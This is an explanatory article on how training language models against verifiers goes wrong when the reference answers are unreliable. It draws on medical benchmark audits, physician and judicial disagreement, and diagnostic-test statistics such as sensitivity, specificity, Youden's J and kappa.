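# Training AI against verifiers when the ground truth is itself unreliable

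## How a verifier trains a model, and where the truth comes in

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers the same question several times, and a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Training then updates the model's parameters to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for refining open language models, introduced the name. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its rewards from a second network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. RLVR replaces that network with the verifier.

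Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. Developers have since extended the method to medicine, science and open-ended writing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that verification in these fields depends on rubrics (written grading criteria) and on other language models acting as judges. The answer key in such fields may be wrong or incomplete, or experts may disagree about it, and the basic training procedure does not detect this.

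### One question, eight answers

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reprints a typical question from MedCalc-Bench, a public collection of medical calculation problems. An 87-year-old man comes into hospital with a fever. He weighs 48 kg, and his blood contains 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. The task is to calculate his creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, a standard estimate of kidney function. For a man the equation is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), which gives 53 × 48 ÷ 100.8, or 25.238 mL/min. The benchmark records this number as the reference answer, and the verifier compares each response with it. Any response within 5% of the reference answer, from 23.98 to 26.50, passes.

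The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating.

The policy first samples a group of responses to the question, say eight, the number Ye and colleagues used when they trained a model on problems of this kind. It draws each word at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ. Suppose two of them reach 25.2, others multiply by 0.85, the equation's coefficient for women, and reach 21.5, and the rest make other errors. The verifier extracts the final number from each response, compares it with 25.238, and gives a reward of 1 to the two that fall inside the margin and 0 to the other six.

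Normalizing turns these rewards into a signal about which responses did better than usual. The most common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the verifier accepts two of the eight responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every word in the accepted responses and lowers it for the rejected ones, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that round's update.

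This setup has many variants. Ye and colleagues, for example, did not divide by the standard deviation, and they reserved a tenth of the reward for answers in a readable format. But the core has not changed. *SpeCal* (November 2026) still described the standard setup as GRPO with a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

In this loop, every word of an accepted response gets the same credit, including any faulty step before the final number. Medical knowledge enters the reward only through the reference answer. If someone had entered 31.0 as the reference answer, the same arithmetic would push the policy toward 31.0. Ye and colleagues observe that changing the reference answer amounts to changing the model's objective.

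### Truth, reference and decision

In the kidney example, the right answer, the recorded answer and the accepted answer are the same, but in other cases they can differ.

The true verdict is whether a response is correct. For MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues define the truth as the answer a conscientious physician would give for a given patient note and question. Usually nobody has observed the true answer, and the reference answer is an estimate of it that a person or program wrote earlier. The verifier's decision is the 1 or 0 it outputs after comparing a response with the reference answer, and the training update uses only this decision.

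The true verdict can itself cause problems, because someone has to define "correct." Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct final answer, then a response that reaches 25.2 through two canceling mistakes is incorrect, and accepting it is an error. Some questions also don't determine a single answer. Ye and colleagues found patient notes that span weeks or months, paired with a question that doesn't specify which day's score the model should compute.

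The reference answer can also be wrong. Another MedCalc-Bench question asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure that doctors use to investigate excess acid in the blood. The note gives no albumin value, but GPT-4, which the benchmark's builders used to extract values from patient notes, apparently used the hemoglobin value of 17.1 g/dL instead. No living patient could have an albumin level that high, and the resulting reference answer was −2.75. The careful response is that the note lacks the necessary information. A verifier that checks against the reference answer would reject that response, even though its comparison works as intended.

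The comparison can also fail when the reference answer is sound. A verifier that matches text character by character may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". A verifier can also accept a response that contains a mistake. A response to the kidney question that misreads the patient's age as 88 arrives at 24.8, which is within the 5% margin, so the update reinforces the misreading along with everything else in the response. A clinician might well consider the difference between 24.8 and 25.2 unimportant. Whether the verifier was wrong to accept the response again depends on what the designer meant by correct.

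A wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject correct responses and accept incorrect ones that contain the same mistake. "Verifier error" means any disagreement between the verifier's decision and the true verdict, whatever its cause.

### Counting the errors

A two-by-two table sorts responses by whether they are correct and whether the verifier accepts them. For example, 200 of 1,000 responses might be correct, and the verifier might accept 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the incorrect ones.

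| | In fact correct | In fact incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 180 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 260 |
| Rejected | 20 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The columns describe the verifier. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that it accepts, here 180 out of 200, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects, here 720 out of 800, also 0.9. The false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus the specificity, so both are 0.1. Prevalence, written *c*, is the share of all responses that are correct, here 0.2. It describes the policy's performance on these questions.

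The rows answer a different question: given that the verifier accepted a response, how likely is the response to be correct? This is the positive predictive value. In the table it is 180 out of 260, or about 69%. In general,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times c}{\text{sensitivity} \times c + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - c)}$$

So nearly a third of the responses that training reinforces are wrong, although the verifier is right nine times out of ten. On an easier set of questions, where 800 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the same verifier accepts 720 of the correct responses and 20 of the 200 incorrect ones, and the predictive value rises to about 97%. On a very hard set, with *c* at 0.05, it falls to about 32%.

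Doctors know this effect well. In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) give the example of an HIV blood test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people have HIV, only about 14% of those who test positive are infected. Among intravenous drug users in Brazil, where the prevalence is 23.1%, the figure is about 95%.

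It would be a mistake to conclude that training goes backward whenever most accepted responses are wrong. Even on the very hard set, a correct response is nine times as likely to earn a reward as an incorrect one, and GRPO works by comparing responses with one another. What is needed is a measure of how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect responses, whatever their proportions. Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950, does this:

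$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

J is the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. In the example, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both easy and hard questions. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 90% of incorrect ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 but a J of 0, because its decisions carry no information about correctness. A verifier with a negative J is misleading because it accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

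Two verifiers with the same J can reinforce quite different amounts of error, because J doesn't determine how often a positive result is correct. Silveira and colleagues compare two tests, one with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.80 and the other with those values swapped. Both have a J of 0.78. When half the patients are ill, a positive result is correct 83% of the time with the first test and 98% with the second.

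The table also doesn't show the pattern of the mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on the true verdict, as if the verifier judged each response correctly and then flipped some verdicts at random. It is systematic if its probability depends on the question or on features of the response. One verifier in their experiments accepts any response that contains a particular word, and another rejects correct answers in a particular format. The −2.75 in the answer key is also a systematic error, because all eight responses to that question are compared with the same wrong number. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. A verifier with random errors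 and one with exploitable errors can have identical two-by-two tables.

### The epidemiologist's version of the problem

We can make these counts only if somebody knows the true verdicts. Epidemiologists have faced the same difficulty for decades. They evaluate a new diagnostic test (the index test) by comparing its results with those of a reference standard, the best available method for deciding who has the disease. A reference standard that made no errors would be a "gold standard", but no test is perfect (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021, *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*). For malaria, the standard is often an expert with a microscope, whose accuracy is usually unknown. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with 200 imaginary patients,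 half of them ill. The reference standard misses 20 of the 100 ill patients and makes no other mistakes. A new test finds 95 of the 100 and also raises no false alarms. But 19 of its 95 correct detections are patients the reference standard missed, so the comparison counts them as false positives. The new test's specificity appears to be 84% instead of 100%, and a hospital might reject it even though it is the better test.

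The vocabulary carries over to RLVR almost word for word, with the slightly odd feature that being ill corresponds to being correct.

| Epidemiology | RLVR |
|---|---|
| Patient | Response |
| True disease status | True verdict |
| Index test | Verifier |
| Positive result | Acceptance |
| Reference standard | Expert judgment or answer key against which someone audits the verifier |
| Prevalence of the disease | Share of responses that are correct, *c* |

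The comparison with diagnostic testing is weakest for the reference standard. In a clinic, the index test and the reference standard are usually separate procedures, such as a blood test and a biopsy. In RLVR, the verifier contains the reference answer, so anyone who audits the verifier against the same answer key is using that key twice. Such an audit can catch formatting failures and bad tolerances, but not a wrong key. For example, when the verifier rejects the careful response to the anion gap question, the audit records a true negative.

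A larger difference is that a policy adapts to its verifier, while patients don't change in response to a medical test. Each update moves the policy's responses toward the kind that the verifier has just accepted. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while conceding that the study design and the population can shift them somewhat in practice. That is reasonable for patients. In training, if the verifier's errors are random, only *c* changes. If they are systematic, sensitivity and specificity can change too, and rates measured on the policy's early responses may no longer hold for its later ones.

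## How reliable reference answers are in medicine and law

Reference answers fail in four different ways, and each calls for its own repair.

The simplest failure is a mistake in reading the facts or applying the rule. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the programs that calculate the reference answers for MedCalc-Bench. The program for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score that sums up a patient's chronic illnesses, contained the misspelled name "liver_diease". As a result, patients with liver disease got no points for it, and correcting the spelling fixes their scores.

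Some questions can't be answered from the information given, such as the anion gap question with no albumin value. Ye and colleagues give another example, a question that asks for a sodium reading corrected for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low. The fix for such questions is to record "unknown" as the reference answer and reward a model for abstaining.

Other questions have several defensible answers, but the answer key lists only one. Doctors convert opioid doses into equivalent doses of morphine, and the conversion for methadone depends on the guideline they use. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was to multiply daily methadone doses above 60 mg by 12, while the current guidance is to multiply by 4.7. A patient on 100 mg a day is taking the equivalent of either 1,200 or 470 mg of morphine a day. Ye and colleagues note that some US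 states still appear to follow the older schedule, so neither number is simply wrong. Either the question has to specify a guideline or the key has to include both answers.

Finally, experts may still disagree when the question is clear and everyone has the same information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists who read breast biopsies had a concordance of 75%, which fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells. Correcting the answer key would not settle those cases, but the key could record how expert opinion divides. Ye and colleagues suggest this for some medical scores, although they use a single number themselves.

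The borders between these categories are blurry. Krohn-Grimberghe lists more than 20 errors in the benchmark's programs, including the use of an older formula for MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. The same paper also gives MELD and the newer MELD 3.0 as an example of competing valid versions. An auditor who treats outdated formulas as mistakes will report a higher error rate than one who treats them as defensible alternatives.

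### Auditing a medical answer key

The first release of MedCalc-Bench contains 11,100 questions on 55 medical scores and equations, with 1,047 set aside for testing. Paying physicians to answer that many questions would have been expensive, so the builders used language models. GPT-3.5 paired patient notes with questions, GPT-4 extracted the values, and a Python script for each score used them to calculate the reference answer. The builders reviewed the test questions by hand.

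Ye and colleagues audited the test questions in three rounds, and kept the physicians for the end because their time was the scarcest resource.

In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, received the patient note, the question, the reference answer and the record of how the builders had derived it. It was instructed to assess whether the answer was clinically sound and to object only to real problems. It assessed every question five times, and an answer counted as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 scores. A physician then picked seven flagged answers from his own field and agreed with the model's criticism of all seven. This offers some reassurance about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many errors the model missed.

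In the second round, the same model calculated each answer from scratch. Ye and colleagues gave it only the note and the question, so that the existing answer could not influence it. The model could look up formulas, run code or reply "unknown". They again ran it five times and generally required four matching results. This produced new answers for 887 questions, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown". Together these are 27.3% of the test set.

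Ye and colleagues say that at least this share of the original answers is likely wrong. They say "at least" because the calculation counts the answers to the other 160 questions, on which the five runs could not agree, as correct. Those questions are probably the hard ones. But the figure also assumes that the new answers are right. Both rounds used the same model, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that if it consistently misunderstands a scoring rule, voting will not reveal the error. The close match between 26.6% and 27.3% is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

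In the third round, three physicians who co-wrote the study worked through 50 questions on which the original and new answers clashed most, in most cases without seeing either answer. The physician's result matched the new answer in 37 cases (74%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 84%) and the original in 10 (20%, 11% to 33%). The small sample leaves considerable uncertainty, but the new answers are clearly better on these questions. The percentages don't describe the whole test set, because the researchers chose these 50 questions for being disputed.

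The physicians' results also complicate the claim of "at least 27.3%". Ten of the 50 suspect answers were acceptable, though some of the ten may have been slightly wrong, since a whole-number score below 20 could be off by one and still count as a match. If the same proportion held for all 286 suspect answers, about 57 would be acceptable and the error rate would be closer to 22%, plus any errors among the remaining questions. The evidence seems to support a rate between a fifth and a third, depending on what counts as an error. An earlier clinician review, which Ye and colleagues cite, recommended removing only 10.3% of the test questions.

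Only one physician worked on each question, so the study couldn't measure how often a second would have agreed. The physicians' comments suggest that a substantial share of the disagreement came from the questions, which often didn't specify a date or a guideline.

Later releases of the benchmark fixed only some of these problems. Krohn-Grimberghe tested models on the "Verified" release and gave them the formula for each score. GPT-5.2, a strong model, answered the questions that a weaker model had failed, and its answers still differed from the key on 58. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of these differences to the model and 19 to the key or the grading, and could not decide about the other 10. The split is rough because it relies partly on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers, but it suggests that when a capable model's answer differs from a medical answer key, the key is wrong fairly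 often.

Many of these mistakes are also systematic, because a wrong coefficient in a script affects every question that uses the script. The benchmark's 10,053 training questions went through the same process, so training on them repeatedly exposes a model to the same wrong rule.

### When physicians grade the same response

Many medical questions have no numerical answer. For these, developers often write criteria that a good response should meet and ask physicians, or a model that imitates them, to apply the criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 HealthBench grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether one response met one criterion, and two physicians graded most pairs of response and criterion.

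The graders disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. That sounds moderate, but most responses passed, and graders who usually say yes will often agree by luck. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In HealthBench, 77% of the grades were passes, and two graders assigning passes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. Agreement is lower for some diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

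Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variance of the grades among possible sources. Differences between physicians in general strictness accounted for 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case, meaning a particular response judged against a particular criterion.

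The 81.8% figure describes variation in the grades, not the share of disagreement that comes from hard cases. Grades also vary because some responses are good and others are bad, and the model has no separate term for that. Two physicians who graded the same case differed 22% of the time, which for yes-or-no grades corresponds to a variance of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation from the published numbers, about three-fifths of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. The rest reflects differences between cases, so part of the 81.8% must be real differences in quality that both graders recognized.

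The rest of the 81.8% may come partly from physicians who consistently see a certain kind of case differently from their colleagues, and partly from physicians who would grade the same case differently on another day. HealthBench cannot separate the two, because no physician graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined a biopsy they had earlier called atypia gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

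Individual strictness accounts for only a small share of the disagreement, so a developer can't get a clean reference by removing harsh or lenient graders. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Accounting for medical specialty also helped little, since none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties showed a reliable difference.

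Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was "reducible" if the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, and "irreducible" if medicine had no settled answer. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with none, an odds ratio of 2.55. When the uncertainty was only irreducible, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with none (odds ratio 1.01).

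Physicians may still disagree about unsettled medicine, because the graders judged only whether a response met a criterion, not which treatment to choose. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can agree that a response was suitably cautious. The ratio of 2.55 may also partly reflect the criteria themselves, since prompts that lack context may attract criteria that are harder to apply. Criteria about seeking more context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30%. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether graders disagree, so clearer prompts would probably help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

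### What stands in for the truth in legal training

Developers of legal AI have taken reference answers from court judgments, exam keys and the outputs of other language models. Most legal questions have no formula that produces an answer, as the Cockcroft-Gault equation does for estimates of kidney function.

*LEGAL∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined the first two. It trained models on CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal judgments, and JEC-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions for the Chinese judicial exam. The reward is a score for matching the recorded answer, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the model's confidence gain, which is how much more strongly the model favors its answer after writing out its reasoning. The multiplier contains no legal knowledge, so if the recorded answer is wrong, it strengthens whatever reasoning makes the model surest of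 that answer.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, relied more fully on courts. They collected Chinese criminal judgments from 2024 to 2026 and extracted the facts, the articles of law that the court applied, the charge and the sentence. The model reads the facts and has to predict the rest. For the sentence, the reward falls smoothly with the relative error:

$$R_{\text{sentence}} = \exp\left(-3 \cdot \frac{|\hat{S} - S|}{S}\right)$$

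Here $S$ is the court's sentence and $\hat{S}$ is the model's prediction. If the court imposed 12 months, predicting 12 earns 1, predicting 15 earns 0.47 and predicting 24 earns 0.05.

A smaller part of the reward checks whether the steps of the response fit together, for example whether the sentence is typical for the charge. But Kang and colleagues estimate what is typical from earlier judgments, so this part also depends on court decisions. The facts given to the model do too, because they come from the same document as the verdict and reflect the version of events the court believed.

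Kang and colleagues call their rewards proxies, and they compared them with expert ratings. Three legal experts judged the reasoning of several models on 800 cases, with a kappa of 0.73. The automatic consistency scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.64 to 0.72, with the weakest correlation for sentencing. This is decent evidence that the scores track what lawyers regard as sound reasoning. Because the experts were rating the models, the results don't show whether the courts had decided correctly.

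*Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supplements the exam key with a language model's opinion. Its training questions are multiple-choice exam questions, mostly from JEC-QA. A second model gives each response a "legal validity" score of 0, 1 or 2, under instructions that cover legal principles, the structure of the argument and the form of citations. This score is not independent of the exam key, because the second model also compares the response with the key. It also counts for little in the total. A well-formatted response with the right choice and a validity score of 0 earns 1.0, while one with the wrong choice and a perfect validity score earns 0.3.

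The exam key also shaped the training examples that Cai and colleagues used before reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answer the questions and kept only the responses that matched the key exactly. For a tenth of the questions where DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the key, they gave another model the question and the key's answer and asked it to explain the answer. If the key was wrong on any of these, the explanation justified the error.

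### How much judges and legal experts vary

When a court judgment serves as the reference answer, its reliability depends partly on whether another judge would have decided the same way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, and cash bail. In matched cases with similar records, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

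Some of this inconsistency may be an illusion, because court records leave out things that a magistrate knows. Manchanda and colleagues read the files of 100 decisions that their models of the magistrates could not explain. All 100 involved an error on a form, an offense in another county, or some detail of the case missing from the database. They excluded such cases from the comparison, but other missing details surely remain. But gaps in the records should lower both percentages, so they can't easily account for the difference between 76% and 55%, which suggests that decisions depend a good deal on who the magistrate is.

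A collection of court outcomes can misrecord what the court decided. One of the 100 files contained a plain mistake of this sort, similar to those found in MedCalc-Bench. The database recorded a personal bond, but the magistrate argued against one in the comments, and the form had several boxes ticked.

Bail decisions are quick and discretionary, so judges may vary less on other legal questions. *JPO* offers weak evidence of this. After training, its 7-billion-parameter model predicted the courts' choice of articles and charges with F1 scores (a measure that balances missed and false predictions) of 0.94 and 0.93, but its average sentencing score was only 0.55. Sentences may vary more from judge to judge than charges do, or they may depend more on details missing from the written facts.

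Appeals are at best an indirect measure of judicial error. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) reports that the US Supreme Court reversed the lower court in 63% of its cases over 35 terms. But the Court usually takes a case because it wants to correct something, so the figure is very weak evidence about the decisions that never reach it. The 50 disputed questions in the MedCalc-Bench audit have the same limitation. Unlike a second medical opinion, a higher court's ruling also prevails by rank, whether or not it is more accurate.

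Studies of legal annotators avoid the problem of rank because they ask people of similar standing the same question. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked two experts in French law whether passages from court decisions applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. The experts agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 passages, with a kappa of 0.33. One said yes to half of the passages and the other to two-thirds. The reference answers for the 339 disputed passages were therefore decided by a third expert, who sided with the stricter of the first two in nearly three-quarters of them.

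The passages were unusually difficult because Floro and colleagues had kept only those that a language model labelled as implicit citations. The same two experts agreed on 98 of 100 passages that the model had rejected. An agreement rate therefore depends on the questions as much as on the experts. Two-thirds of the best classifier's false positives were on the disputed passages, and some of those apparent errors may match the outvoted expert's label.

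Reliability also depends heavily on the task. It was at the low end in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where five annotators judged whether a rewritten legal sentence had kept its meaning. It was higher in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), where annotators decided whether a judgment's reasoning was formalistic. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three annotators check whether models' answers about European human rights cases contained the expected steps.

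| Question for the annotators | Source | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rewritten sentence kept its legal meaning? | *JUDGEBERT* | 26% | 0.10 |
| Does the answer contain the expected step? | *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | 97% | 0.14 |
| Does the passage apply the article? | Floro and colleagues | 67% | 0.33 |
| Is the judgment's reasoning formalistic? | *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* | not given | 0.65 |
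| Is this step of the reasoning satisfactory? | Kang and colleagues | not given | 0.73 |

The human rights study shows why kappa alone can mislead. Its annotators agreed 97% of the time, but almost every answer contained the step, so they would have agreed about 96.5% of the time by chance. That left little room for agreement beyond chance, which is what kappa measures. The kappa of 0.14 therefore reflects how rarely the step was missing more than it reflects disagreement among the lawyers.

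Part of the disagreement comes from how reviewers grade answers, not from the law. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that reviewers' agreement about correctness rose by 11% when they graded an answer in pieces fixed in advance instead of scoring the whole answer on a five-point scale. For many legal datasets, the level of agreement is unknown because, as *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* notes, many studies use a single annotator or don't report the figure.

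### Does a court find the right answer or make it?

Whether any of this variation counts as error depends on what a court does when it decides a case.

On one view, the law already contains an answer, which the judge tries to find. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a strong version of this view, in which even hard cases generally have a right answer. A judgment is then evidence of that answer, much like a pathologist's reading of a biopsy, and it can be wrong even if nobody appeals. This fits how lawyers talk, since appeal courts say that a lower court erred and dissenting judges say that the majority did. But in a hard case, nobody has an independent way to check who was right.

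On the rival view, the decision itself makes the answer right. The matter is legally open until the court rules, and afterward the ruling is the law for the people involved. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote of the Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". This view explains why a judgment has its full effect even when most lawyers dislike it. But it also has the odd implication that a judge who is still deliberating has nothing to get right, because any decision would be correct once made.

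The two positions lead to opposite conclusions about the bail figures. If the matched cases really were alike and each pair had one right outcome, at least one magistrate was wrong in every pair where the two differed. They differed in about 45% of pairs, so the average error rate must be at least 22.5%. If the magistrate's decision is what makes an outcome right, the same figures contain no errors, because each outcome is correct for its own defendant.

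What counts as a wrong reference answer in law depends on whether court judgments are evidence of the true verdict or make the law themselves. If they are evidence, the true verdict is hidden, and someone could try to estimate the error rate of a collection of judgments, as epidemiologists do for a diagnostic test. If they make the law, a recorded outcome is wrong only when someone has copied it incorrectly or a higher court has replaced it. The dataset then needs careful transcription and regular updates, but there is no hidden error rate to estimate.

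The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a middle position between them in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that legal terms have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where their application is uncertain. A court can get the law wrong in the core, even if its decision stands, but in the penumbra it has to choose how the term applies. Floro and colleagues use this distinction to explain their experts' disputes, many of which concerned whether a passage was applying the law or only describing the facts.

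How reliable a court's sentence is as a reference answer depends on which question the developer wants the model to answer. Kang and colleagues describe their task as judgment prediction, so the question is what sentence the court imposed, which has one correct answer that anyone can look up. A user who wants legal advice is more likely to be asking what sentence the law supports, and that question may have a range of correct answers. The reward is the same in either case. When the court imposed 12 months, a response of 15 months earns 0.47, even if the law allows both and another judge would have chosen 15.

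## How a faulty reference distorts the measured accuracy of a verifier

The experts and answer keys used as a reference make mistakes, so comparing a verifier with them gives only its apparent sensitivity and specificity, which can be far from the true values. If the verifier and the reference make unrelated mistakes, the verifier looks worse than it is. If they make the same mistakes, it can look better than it is, and a mediocre verifier whose mistakes exactly match the reference's looks perfect.

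### When the mistakes are unrelated

Suppose a policy has written 2,000 responses, half of them correct, so *c* is 0.5. A reviewer reads them all, and her verdicts serve as the reference. She recognizes 90% of the correct responses and 80% of the incorrect ones. The verifier is more accurate, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9. Assume for now that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among the correct responses, the verifier is equally likely to err whether or not the reviewer did, and the same holds among the incorrect ones.

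The reviewer approves 900 of the correct responses and, by mistake, 200 of the incorrect ones. Of these 1,100, the verifier accepts 855 correct responses and 20 incorrect ones, so its apparent sensitivity is 875 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.80. The reviewer rejects the other 900 responses, of which 800 are incorrect and 100 are correct. The verifier rejects 720 of the 800 and 5 of the 100, so its apparent specificity is 725 ÷ 900, or about 0.81. In the audit, 400 of the verifier's decisions count as errors, but in 275 of those cases the verifier was right and the reviewer was wrong.

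In general, with V for the verifier and R for the reference,

$$Se_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{c\,Se_V\,Se_R + (1-c)(1-Sp_V)(1-Sp_R)}{c\,Se_R + (1-c)(1-Sp_R)}$$

$$Sp_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{(1-c)\,Sp_V\,Sp_R + c\,(1-Se_V)(1-Se_R)}{(1-c)\,Sp_R + c\,(1-Se_R)}$$

The denominators are the shares of responses that the reviewer approves and rejects. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive these formulas and calculate how far the measured values fall below the true ones. The shortfall in sensitivity is the share of the reviewer's approvals that are wrong, multiplied by the verifier's Youden's J. Here that is 200/1,100 × 0.85, or 0.15. The shortfall in specificity is the share of her rejections that are wrong, also multiplied by J. Here that is 100/900 × 0.85, or 0.09.

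If the errors are independent and the verifier's J is positive, its apparent sensitivity and specificity can't exceed the true values. They fall further below the true values for a better verifier, because its J is larger. A perfect verifier accepts only 900 of the 1,100 responses that the reviewer approved and rejects only 800 of the 900 that she turned down, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.82 and its apparent specificity is 0.89.

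The distortion also depends on *c*, the fraction of responses that are correct. If *c* is 10%, the same verifier and reviewer produce an apparent sensitivity of 0.38 and an apparent specificity of 0.89. The apparent sensitivity is so low because two-thirds of the reviewer's approvals are mistakes. If *c* is 90%, the apparent sensitivity is 0.93 and the apparent specificity is 0.45. Successful training raises *c*, so an auditor who repeats the comparison during training could see the apparent accuracy change a great deal even though the verifier stays the same.

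Errors like this have led researchers to discard at least one useful medical test. They compared a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, with bacterial culture and dropped the blood test after measuring its specificity at 73.1%. Lim and colleagues later used latent class models to estimate that culture detects only about 62% of cases and that the blood test's specificity is about 95%.

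### When the verifier repeats the reference's mistakes

Now suppose a developer trains a verifier that imitates the reviewer exactly. It accepts the 200 incorrect responses she approves and rejects the 100 correct ones she turns down, so its true sensitivity and specificity are the same as hers. The audit finds no disagreements between them, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 1.

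| Verifier | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Errs independently of the reviewer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Copies the reviewer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The audit puts the worst of the three first. An audit that reuses the verifier's own answer key comes close to the bottom row.

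Most real cases lie between independence and copying, and Subtil and colleagues describe them with two covariances. Among correct responses, ξ is the share that the verifier and the reviewer both accept, minus the share that both would accept if their errors were independent. Among incorrect responses, ε is the same difference. Both apparent values then gain an extra term:

$$Se_{\text{apparent}} = Se_{\text{independent}} + \frac{c\,\xi + (1-c)\,\varepsilon}{P_R}, \qquad Sp_{\text{apparent}} = Sp_{\text{independent}} + \frac{c\,\xi + (1-c)\,\varepsilon}{1-P_R}$$

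Here $P_R$ is the share of responses that the reviewer approves, 0.55 in the example, and the "independent" values come from the earlier formulas.

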